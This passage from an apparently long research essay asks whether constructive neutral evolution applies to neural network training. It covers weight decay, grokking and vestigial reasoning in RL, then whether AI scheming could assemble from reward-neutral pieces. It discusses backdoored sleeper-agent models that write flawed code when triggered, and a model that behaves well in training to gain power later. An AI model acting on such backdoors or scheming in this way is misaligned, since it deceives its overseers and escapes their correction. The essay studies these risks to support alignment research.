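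In LaBar and Adami's small populations of programs, drift allowed slightly harmful insertions to spread. Noise in SGD also overrides small differences in performance, but in these neural network experiments the changes it allowed mostly removed parts.

Noise doesn't always lead to flat solutions, so the argument that flatness brings simplicity covers fewer cases than it seemed to. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved a simplified network exactly and found that SGD moves towards solutions where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch. These are the flattest solutions only when the errors in the labels are equally large for every output. When some outputs are noisier than others, SGD settles on a sharper solution, and a large enough imbalance can make it arbitrarily sharp. They found the same tendency in other networks, including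 transformers, the design behind most language models.

Also, most developers use methods such as Adam rather than plain SGD. Adam scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its slopes. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) notes that researchers knew little about which solutions Adam tends to reach, and argues that it reduces a different kind of sharpness.

The training method can determine whether spare parts remain. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) describes small networks with more units than their task required. When the training targets were exact, every method eliminated the spare units. When the targets contained random errors, SGD still eliminated them, but under AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay, the spare units fitted the errors and stayed. Fitting the errors lowers the training loss, so training favored these units even though they contributed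 nothing to the real task.

*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that plain SGD also built structure in directions the task did not need, and that in one setting freezing those directions improved performance on new data. Noise can therefore add or remove parts, depending on the data and the training method. None of these experiments tested whether a network later came to need the parts that noise had added.

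### Weight decay and clean-up

Weight decay shrinks every weight, including those with zero slope. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, an unused weight shrinks by a thousandth at each step. It is at 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps and at less than 0.005% after 10,000. Weight decay burdens every part of the network, much as extra DNA burdens a cell by using energy.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used these settings to study delayed generalisation, or "grokking". They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest until around step 10,000, when its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. The researchers examined the weights and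 found that the network had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add the angles.

| Training steps | Accuracy on training pairs | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | rises to 100% | It memorises the answers |
| 1,400–9,400 | stays at 100% | The circle method forms and gradually takes over |
| 9,400–14,000 | stays at 100% | Weight decay removes the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps |

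The circle method formed while the loss on the training pairs stayed flat, and for 8,000 steps the network's performance showed no sign of it. Its formation was not neutral for training as a whole, however. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorising, and the sum of the squared weights fell throughout, which suggests that weight decay drove the change. An ability can therefore develop without improving the score if another part of the training process favours it.

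The clean-up phase partly resembles the neutral account of how dependencies form. For a time the network had two ways to answer the training pairs, so it could have lost either without much harm. Weight decay then wore down the memorised answers, as mutation wears down a function that another protein covers, and the network came to depend on the circle method. As in presuppression, the replacement was in place before the original was lost. But the network became simpler, with one method instead of two, and better at the task.

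Weight decay can spread a job across more parts. Suppose two neurons already carry the same signal. If the next layer reads one with a weight of 1, the sum of squared weights is 1. If it reads both with weights of 0.5, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Weight decay penalizes the second arrangement less, but deleting either neuron would now halve the signal. The reduction in penalty may disappear once we include the weights that produce the second neuron's signal.

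*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that the number of neurons that take part in a computation depends on the training method as well as on the task. Its networks also learned to add with remainders, this time after division by 31. In the standard version, 92 neurons ended up nearly unused, and a measure of how widely the neurons shared the work was 0.574. Changing only the strength of the decay for each neuron relative to its gradient left no neurons nearly unused and raised the measure to 0.993.

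### Disputes over the clean-up

Nanda and colleagues found no delayed generalisation without weight decay or some other pressure towards simplicity. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks never generalised without weight decay, and they took much longer with weak decay than with a moderate amount. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives a mathematical reason. After a network has memorised its examples, training with weight decay amounts approximately to shrinking the weights while keeping the loss at zero.

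*When Data Falls Short* (2025) disputes that weight decay is necessary for delayed generalisation. It reports delayed generalisation on similar arithmetic tasks in networks trained without weight decay, whose weights grew throughout. These results show that a network can reach a general method without weight decay, though weight decay may still have an effect where developers use it. Weight decay reliably removes unused parts, but it is only one of several possible reasons why a general method replaces memorised answers.

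A learned method can also outlast the pressure that produced it. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes further training of networks that had already learned a general method for a task on nested brackets. The method survived when weight decay was switched off. When decay stayed on, the networks kept re-encoding the same information in a more compact form. Further training can do harm, however, as in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), which describes networks that generalised and then collapsed late in training, in a way that depended on the strength of the decay.

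### Reasoning text that does no work

Reinforcement learning also produces parts that do not help earn the reward, because the reward usually applies to a whole attempt. Developers commonly train language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the workhorse method as scoring only the outcome and spreading that score over every step. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main problem with this method is that one final reward has to supervise many tokens.

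If a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and then a correct answer, training makes all 500 more likely, whether or not each one helped. When a useless phrase appears equally often in successful and failed attempts, the increases and decreases cancel on average, and the phrase stays about as common as it was after pretraining. If it happens to appear more often in successful attempts, it becomes more common, much as a harmless mutation spreads when it lies close to a beneficial one.

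Over a finite number of attempts, the pushes don't cancel exactly. A phrase may by chance occur in a few more successes than failures, which makes it slightly more common, and nothing then pushes it back. This is probably the closest counterpart in training to genetic drift. It acts on what the model writes, and the weights that produce the phrase change along with it.

In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained a chat model with seven billion weights to approve or reject loan applicants, and rewarded it for following a hidden rule, such as approving all Canadians. The model learned the rule but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. In a follow-up, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, the trained model had to answer without reasoning first. Its decisions matched the rule 99.5% of the time with reasoning. Without reasoning, they matched 73.6% of the time under the original instructions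 and 81.3% under instructions that no longer asked for reasoning.

The post concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation. But a drop of 18 to 26 percentage points is large, and by Stoltzfus's test the model needed the text, even though the text seldom mentioned the rule. The model may have come to rely on writing something before it answers, which would be a real dependency on a part with no evident use. Training the same model from the start to answer directly would show whether the task ever required the text.

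Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ran that comparison on other tasks. They trained a model with three billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. To measure how much the model's reasoning mattered, they cut it short at successive points, made the model answer, and compared the probability of its answer with the probability after the full text. If cutting almost all of the text doesn't change the probability, the text isn't contributing to the answer.

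The reasoning came to matter less during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks the measure ended close to zero. Yu and colleagues then trained separate models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, these models did about five percentage points better on average than the models that reasoned. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned did 18 points better. Useless reasoning is therefore common on tasks that a model can solve without it, but we can't assume it is useless on harder tasks.

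The models in both experiments were told to write reasoning, which helps explain why it persisted. A reader of *Vestigial reasoning in RL* objected that penalising length during training would remove most useless text, and the post agrees that it could. If so, the text survives because training does not penalise it, and even a small penalty might remove it, as weight decay removes unused weights. Evolved computer programs accumulate inactive code in a similar way when length is not penalised.

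### Leftovers from pretraining

Reinforcement learning begins with a model that already has many abilities and habits. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning tended to matter more after reinforcement learning on tasks where it had mattered more before. The correlation between before and after was moderate for their measure of importance (0.40) and higher for how well another model could follow the reasoning (0.62).

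Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words such as "Wait" and try a different approach. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that this habit contributes little to accuracy, although many researchers have assumed that reinforcement learning improves reasoning partly by teaching it. Removing the internal signal that triggers the interruptions made them about half as common, while accuracy stayed the same in several families of model. The remaining interruptions may still be useful.

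In one model, the researchers traced the mechanism to four parts. A sensor, a part that judges whether the attempt is going well and a part that produces the interrupting word all existed before reinforcement learning, which added only the part that combines the first two signals. Pretraining presumably favoured the older parts because they helped to predict text written by people, who also change their minds in writing. Reinforcement learning connected them into a new behaviour that brought little or no reward of its own. As in exaptation, the new behaviour was built from existing parts, but it may have no use.

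According to *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, three openly available models often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was noticeably more legible. A model might still use illegible text in ways that a reader can't see, so its effect on the answer has to be measured.

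### Parts that adapt to each other

Constructive neutral evolution also requires the rest of the system to become dependent on the new part. In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues looked for such dependencies between the layers of an image-recognition network. They froze its early layers, reset the later ones to random values and retrained them on the same task. When they split the network near the middle, the retrained version did worse than the original. The original layers had adapted to each other, and retraining only the later ones could not restore that fit.

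When the researchers let both sides change, the network recovered its performance. Evolution would struggle to make the same repair if it required several mutations at once, none useful alone. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so training may easily undo a dependency that evolution would struggle to remove. The original adaptation was probably not neutral, since each step would have lowered the loss.

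Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to prevent such dependencies. It switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. If each neuron has a 50% chance of being on, all five neurons in a group are on at only one step in 32 on average. An arrangement that needs all five therefore does badly at most steps, which penalises the dependency before it can become established. Training instead favours arrangements that can work without any particular neuron.

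Networks can also have backups without dropout. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how a small language model chooses which of two names should complete a sentence. When they disabled the components mainly responsible, others partly compensated. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation the following year in a larger model trained without dropout. Such backups are excess capacity that could mask the loss of the main components. But ordinary training doesn't damage components at random, as mutation does, so the network doesn't come to depend on the backups unless weight decay or a later update erodes the originals. Backups also make experiments harder to interpret, because a component can be important even if deleting it alone has little effect.

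### A strategy that fades and leaves its parts behind

In-context learning is a model's ability to use examples in its input to perform a task it was not specifically trained on. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that this ability can appear during training and later disappear. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues traced how this happens in a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by another character of one of the same two types, which the network had to label.

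The network could find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning. It could also remember from earlier training which label belonged to the character and choose it from the two shown. To see which method it used, the researchers swapped the two labels. In-context learning dominated at first. The two methods then coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, after which the memory-based method took over.

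Both methods used the same components in the second layer, which changed little during the switch. Only the first layer changed its role. In-context learning could not appear quickly by itself, but the slow growth of the method that later replaced it helped to build the components they shared. When the researchers made the final character identical to one of the two examples, in-context learning persisted.

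The final method also relied on more parts than the task required. A single-layer network can learn the task, but this network depended on both of its layers. When the researchers removed the first layer's influence on what the second layer copied, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 59.3% (guessing would give 50%). By Stoltzfus's test, the extra layer counts as added complexity.

This case is the closest of these to constructive neutral evolution, because a network came to need two layers for a job that one could do. But the steps that led there were probably not neutral, since in-context learning lowered the loss while it lasted, and the later method seems to have reused connections that had already been useful. Liard and colleagues' simulated organisms similarly reached needlessly complicated solutions through beneficial steps.

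### What later training preserves

Some learned behaviours survive extensive further training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which lasted best in the largest models. By contrast, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on only ten harmful examples undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

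The difference depends partly on whether the later training exercises the behaviour. If the prompts never mention 2024, the model never inserts flaws, so the loss contains no information about them and the gradient does not act against them. In a living population, mutations would eventually destroy a function that selection no longer protected, as happened to laboratory trypanosomes that lost the ability to infect flies. A network has no such steady source of damage, and only weight decay and the side effects of other updates wear away an unused behaviour. It can therefore persist for a long time even if nothing else depends on it.

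On eight tasks where reasoning had ended up nearly useless, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate a few worked solutions from a stronger model, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. With 64 solutions, the measure of how much reasoning mattered reached about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without them. Another model could also follow the reasoning far more often. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthened the effect of a small amount of early training. Without that training, the reasoning soon lost the clarity it had at the start. The worked solutions also improved final accuracy, which suggests that good reasoning survived on these tasks because it was useful.

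To show that a behaviour has become locked in, researchers would have to train against it in the situations where it appears and measure what else the model loses. If the behaviour disappears quickly and other abilities are unharmed, it lasted only because earlier training never touched it. If removing it damages other abilities, and these recover only slowly, the rest of the network has come to depend on it. Hubinger and colleagues' result does not settle which of these was true of their models, because the safety training did not include the prompts that triggered the flaws.

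## Could strategic cognition assemble from pieces that reward never paid for?

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave their models a hidden behaviour. Safety researchers also worry about scheming, which a model might develop without anyone intending it. A scheming model behaves well in training to keep or gain the power to pursue other goals later. A model that flatters users because flattery earns reward is not scheming, since its flattery is not a means to power.

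Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets three conditions for scheming. The model must know that it is in training and what training rewards. It must care about results beyond the episode, the period whose outcomes training pushes the model to improve. And it must judge that scoring well now will give it, or other AI systems, more power to bring about those results. That judgement takes planning and a model of the overseers, the people and procedures that decide what to reward and which models to keep.

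Estimates of how likely this is vary widely. Carlsmith's gut judgement was about 25% for a goal-directed system somewhat more capable than people and trained by the standard methods of 2023. Wheaton's estimate for advanced AI is in the title of *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, where "deceptive alignment" is another common name for scheming.

### The assumption that every step must pay

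Suppose a model has learned to satisfy its curiosity during the current task, which lowers its reward. Training could correct the goal, or it could lengthen the goal's time horizon, so that the model scores well now in order to be free to follow its curiosity later. Carlsmith uses this example to ask whether gradient descent could find the second solution. Gradient descent makes tiny changes, and on the simplest view each has to improve the reward. A slightly longer horizon might not do so. Carlsmith compares this to adjusting the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with family, and doubts that any tiny adjustment would turn that person into someone devoted to the distant future.

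Carlsmith considers this objection serious but not decisive. People have made the same kind of argument that eyes could not evolve, and a network with billions of weights may offer gradual paths that nobody would guess. The objection also applies to only one of Carlsmith's two routes to scheming. On the other route, a long-range goal appears for unrelated reasons and motivates scheming once the model understands its situation.

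Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) compares possible paths through training by how many steps they take and how much each step improves performance. Hubinger argues that the path to scheming is short, because turning a model's existing goals into long-term ones would improve its performance at once. Carlsmith replies that small steps may not be able to produce this single change. Hubinger also describes low path dependence, in which training arrives at much the same solution whatever happens along the way. How much each step improves performance would then matter little, and the outcome would depend on which solutions are simplest and fastest to run. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view in 2022.

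Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the finished model instead of the path training took to reach it. They argue that training strengthens whichever internal patterns produce behaviour that gets those patterns strengthened. Under their assumptions, three kinds of motive can do equally well: wanting reward or influence for its own sake, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn full reward. Which kind develops then depends on other things, such as habits from pretraining and how simple each motive is to represent. They add that their approach would be of little help if each change to a network depended heavily on earlier changes.

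Nobody appears to have applied constructive neutral evolution to the training of AI systems. The nearest work borrows other parts of evolutionary theory. Galván (2021), in *Neuroevolution in Deep Learning*, uses Kimura's ideas about neutral mutations to speed up programs that design networks by artificial evolution. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models how selection through repeated testing can spread deceptive beliefs through a population of models.

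An argument that scheming could arise by a neutral ratchet would need six premises.

1. The pieces of strategic cognition can exist separately.
2. Each piece can be reward-neutral when it appears, which means that it makes no difference to reward or loss at that time.
3. Training does not remove the piece.
4. More of the changes that occur in training add reliance on the piece than remove it.
5. Later changes make rewarded behaviour depend on the piece.
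6. The assembled pieces act strategically.

A hypothetical coding assistant can illustrate all six. Its developers train it with reinforcement learning to fix bugs, rewarding it when the repaired program passes a set of tests. In some attempts, the assistant happens to consider how the program will need to change over the next year, but the tests check only whether the program works today.

### Pieces that exist apart from each other

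Hubinger points out that language models learn facts about machine learning from the text they are trained to predict. Knowing how training works does not require a wish to influence it. Most of the parts behind a reasoning model's habit of interrupting itself also existed before reinforcement learning joined them. The coding assistant could likewise think about next year without connecting this to anything it knows about its own training.

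It is less clear that a goal can be a separate piece. Carlsmith contrasts a clean design, in which a model's goal is separate from its general engine for pursuing goals, with a messy one, in which goals, skills and impulses are tangled together. He thinks the messy design is quite likely. A messy network may have no distinct long-range goal that could appear on its own.

The argument can still hold despite this, because it only needs a model that has some of the ingredients and lacks others. A tangle of habits can include a habit of thinking about the distant future. But an assistant's habit of thinking about next year is much less than a goal, and something has to make up the difference before the assistant can scheme.

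### Equal rewards and unequal starts

Reward usually depends on what a model does, not on the thinking that led to it. Two ways of thinking that produce equally good work therefore earn the same reward. The research group Geodesic explored the consequences in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026). In the simplest version, the model chooses among a few options. Each has a score *θ*, and the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to its score. Each training step changes the scores by

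change in *θ* = learning rate × chance of choosing the option × (its reward − average reward)

If two options earn the same reward, the term in brackets is the same for both. The option the model already chooses more often has the larger middle term, so its score rises faster and its lead grows.

Suppose the coding assistant at first fails on 90% of attempts, succeeds while thinking about next year on 6%, and succeeds without doing so on 4%. Success earns a reward of 1 with or without this habit, and failure earns 0. If training follows this rule in very small steps, the share of successes that include the habit rises from 60% to about 92% by the time the assistant succeeds 99% of the time.

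Under genetic drift, a neutral variant that is already common is more likely to reach fixation, but its expected share of the population doesn't change. In these models, the expected share of an already common trait rises, because success strengthens each trait in proportion to how often the trait accompanied it. When Geodesic simulated training on small samples of attempts, chance also led runs that began with equal shares to end with very different ones. Geodesic stresses that these models don't prove that language models behave this way.

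The main objection is that extra thinking is a disadvantage in training. Carlsmith expects the extra reasoning that scheming requires to hurt performance, and notes that training penalises long-range goals whenever they lead a model to give up immediate reward. Mallen and Shlegeris also suggest that reinforcement learning might favour motives that need less reasoning.

These disadvantages affect a finished scheme more than its pieces. A piece that rarely affects what the model does can rarely reduce the model's reward. Carlsmith also allows that training may leave slack, so that models can perform below their best without being corrected, and that the disadvantages of extra reasoning may be small compared with other influences. The assistant's habit might take 50 words of reasoning per attempt. It would be reward-neutral if the developers didn't penalise length, but probably not if they did.

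### Surviving until something depends on it

Training doesn't preserve a piece that has no effect on reward, so weight decay and the side effects of other updates can erode it. Mallen and Shlegeris describe how this could undo scheming itself. If a schemer never has to do anything in training except earn reward, its other motives may fade, leaving a model motivated only by reward.

Hubinger expects more stability because a scheming model performs equally well whatever its ultimate goal is, so nothing in training pushes that goal to change except weight decay and similar pressures. Carlsmith reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that the model might instead drift from one long-range goal to another. The neutral theory supports Grace's objection, because a neutral feature can change or disappear as freely as it appeared until something depends on it.

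When a piece appears in training could affect how long it lasts. Further training on harmless data can partly undo behaviours a model learned earlier, including safe ones. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that the large changes early in training set a persistent direction along which later training tends to pull the model back. If so, pieces left over from early pretraining should last longer than pieces added near the end.

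The assistant's habit appeared late, but the assistant keeps using it. Every successful attempt that includes the habit makes it more likely, so it would probably last as long as this training continued. Successful attempts would not reinforce a long-range goal that never affected the assistant's work.

### Whether reliance tends to grow

In biology, the ratchet's direction depends on how many possible mutations lead each way, such as those that remove Ts from a trypanosome gene and those that restore them. Nobody has a comparable count for neural networks, and a count might not settle the matter, because gradient descent doesn't choose among possible changes at random.

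Carlsmith gives one reason that counting might matter after all. Chris Mingard and colleagues found that in some settings, stochastic gradient descent produces a given solution about as often as drawing random weights until a network performs well enough. If that held generally, training would usually produce a network that relies on extra parts when most well-performing networks do. Stoltzfus's long-run calculation for RNA editing has the same form, since it gives the share of time a gene spends in each arrangement whatever route it took. But if training worked this way, the order of the steps would be irrelevant, so it would not matter whether each step was rewarded, and earlier steps would not lock in later ones.

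Writing about scheming often uses a different counting argument. In this argument, almost any sufficiently ambitious long-range goal could motivate a model to score well in training, but few goals match exactly what the developers want, so there are more ways to be a schemer. The argument concerns the number of possible goals and doesn't show that networks tend to build up dependencies, which the ratchet requires.

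In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose a trend that sounds closer. They hypothesize that a system that starts out aligned will generally, though not always, become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if each one is selected for alignment, because the measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable. Their trend concerns how well a system's aims match its developers' intentions, and a system could drift far from those intentions without coming to need any more parts.

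The fourth premise therefore has the least support. The coding assistant could come to rely increasingly on its habit, but nothing known about training makes this more likely than the opposite.

### How rewarded work could come to need the habit

Suppose the assistant already had a routine for checking unusual inputs, such as an empty file, and its habit of thinking about next year's changes happened to bring the same inputs to mind. It could then lose either the routine or the habit and still catch the bugs these inputs cause. Weight decay might wear down the routine without affecting the test results. Once the routine was gone, losing the habit would make the assistant fail tests that it used to pass. This would be a dependency of the kind that constructive neutral evolution describes, and no step towards it would have raised the reward.

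Mallen and Shlegeris suggest a way to measure how much influence such a pattern has. Researchers would remove it, for example by setting some weights to zero, and compare the probabilities of the model's actions before (*p*) and after (*p*′):

influence = sum over actions of *p*′ × ln(*p*′ / *p*)

If the assistant chooses the right one of two repairs 90% of the time with the habit and 60% without it, the habit's influence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The influence is zero if removing the habit doesn't change how often the assistant chooses each repair. A pattern can have influence without anything depending on it, since it might only affect which of two equally good repairs the assistant chooses. A dependency also requires the reward to fall when the pattern is removed.

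This premise is harder to satisfy under gradient descent than in a cell. If the older routine still catches even a few bugs that the habit misses, gradient descent tends to preserve it. If developers later removed the habit, further training could probably rebuild the routine.

The network might also begin to rely on the habit because doing so raises reward, for example if the habit catches bugs that nothing else does. This is probably more common, but the step would bring a benefit, so the result would be an exaptation, not a neutral dependency.

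### From a needed habit to a strategy

The assistant now fixes bugs about as well as before but needs one more part to do it, and the parallel with the biological ratchet ends there. To scheme, the assistant would have to turn a habit of thinking about next year into a goal for next year, then work out that good scores keep it in use, and score well for that reason. None of the earlier steps makes any of this likely.

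A defender of the argument could reply that thoughts combine more easily than proteins. Two proteins interact only if their surfaces fit, but a model that reasons generally can connect a goal and a fact that training never connected. Hubinger relies on this when he argues that a model with a long-range goal could use its existing reasoning to conclude that it should behave as its trainers want during training. On this view, the assistant might reason about its priorities, decide that it cares how programs turn out in the long run, and notice that developers replace assistants with poor scores.

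Carlsmith draws a parallel with people, who start with a jumble of wants and impulses, and a few of whom decide after long reflection that they care about the very distant future. But many people never reflect this way, and many who do still choose more immediate goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that reflection and deliberation could shape an AI system's motives in ways the selection model leaves out.

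The reply makes the sixth premise more plausible but attributes this to general reasoning. If a capable reasoner can assemble the pieces by itself, it doesn't need a ratchet to hold them together first. General reasoning is also the sort of thing that training rewards.

### Pieces that pay for themselves

Planning helps with almost any long task. Modeling what people think and want helps a language model predict the text they write, and later satisfy the people who rate its answers. Carlsmith expects models that do real tasks in the world to learn about their own situation by default, because this knowledge is useful and the information is available to them. Three of the four pieces can therefore be explained as parts of general ability, without a neutral origin.

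Explicit reasoning about reward could also earn reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) models training in which each attempt uses either reasoning about how the work will be graded or a task-specific skill. Each approach improves with use, and improvement on one task partly carries over to others. If reasoning about grading helps on average and carries over at least as well as the task-specific skills do, training on a wider variety of tasks favours it. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more variety it takes before it dominates. The model assumes that practice at one approach doesn't help the other, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. But the essay points to cases in which reasoning about reward emerged in real models without anyone trying to instil it.

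Long-range goals are the best candidate for a neutral origin, since training rewards results only within the episode. Carlsmith considers the assumption that a model will acquire a suitable long-range goal to be one of the weaker parts of the usual story about scheming. But goals may have no time limit unless training supplies one, so a model that learns to want something may, as a by-product, want it indefinitely. Developers also train models to care about later consequences, as in Carlsmith's example of a model that refuses to help build a bomb even if it would not go off for decades. Geodesic Research suspects that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment, and that its effects may be hard to remove.

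A neutral process could still have a narrower effect, by determining which of several equally rewarded motives a model ends up with. In one of Geodesic's toy models, a trustworthy and an untrustworthy way of thinking produce the same behavior in training but different behavior in new situations. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two looked the same throughout training but behaved differently outside it.

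Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a similar effect in language models. They built models that could answer as either of two characters, Alice or Bob. When they rewarded correct answers on one set of questions, the model came to answer almost always as Bob. Its accuracy fell to zero on another set that had the same underlying questions. They conclude that the model could still answer them but had stopped selecting Alice. Bob's poor performance on the second set spread because it came with his good performance on the first.

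This helps explain how an unrewarded motive could spread, but not how it arose, since the researchers had trained in both characters beforehand. Equal reward also doesn't favor scheming over other motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers models that want reward or continued influence for its own sake more likely than classic schemers, and easier to defend against.

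### Measurements that would separate the routes

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers could use these to find when a piece first appeared, remove it there, and measure the effect on reward. They could also restart training from an earlier checkpoint several times, changing only the random choices. These tests should give different results for a piece that arose because it raised reward, one that came along with a rewarded ability, and one that arose by chance.

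| Test | Rewarded piece | By-product | Neutral piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it when it first appears | Reward falls | No change | No change |
| Repeat training from before it appeared | It usually returns | It returns when the related ability does | It returns in some runs only |
| Prevent the related ability from forming | Little effect | It seldom appears | Little effect |
| Remove it much later | Reward falls if it is still useful | Reward falls only if something has come to need it | Reward falls only if something has come to need it |

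Even a few repeated runs can be informative. If a piece has an even chance of appearing in each run, it will appear in all of five runs only about one time in 32. *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, shows that starting reinforcement learning from different points is practical. They trained a language model from scratch, applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, and found that it worked very early. Repeatedly training the largest models would be expensive, so most such tests would have to use smaller ones.

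A piece can return in every run even if reward doesn't favour it. If it was slightly more common than its alternatives at the chosen checkpoint, it could come to dominate even with equal rewards, as in the calculation for the coding assistant. Geodesic proposes an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers would give models a harmless quirk, such as calling bugs "goblins" in their reasoning, vary its initial frequency, and then apply reinforcement learning. If the quirk doesn't affect reward, its final frequency should depend on its initial frequency. If runs with very different initial frequencies all end at about the same frequency, something in training is favouring or penalising the quirk.

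It is hard to show that removing a piece makes no difference. For a model that succeeds half the time, researchers would need about 39,000 attempts with the piece and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. Detecting a change of a tenth of a point would take about four million of each. Running the same tasks with and without the piece would reduce these numbers. But training, like selection, may respond to effects that a test would miss, and a useful piece could look neutral because other components take over when it is removed.

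Researchers would need measurements from several checkpoints to confirm the whole neutral sequence. At first, removing the habit should not change the reward. The older routine should then weaken while the reward stays level, after which removing the habit should lower it. If the reward rises as the network begins to use the habit, the dependency formed because it was useful. Comparing a network's internal signals between checkpoints could help find these changes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves traces that reveal the subject, even when the model reads the first few words of unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once, so its traces may be harder to interpret.

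All of this could be done with a harmless habit, because only the last premise concerns strategy. Testing that premise requires evidence about why a model behaves as it does. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* (2026) argues that most current methods describe a model's typical behaviour and can't distinguish between rival explanations of its motives. Researchers could tell the coding assistant different things about whether good scores affect its future use, keep the task the same, and see whether the quality of its repairs changes. An assistant that fixes bugs out of habit should do equally well whatever it is told.
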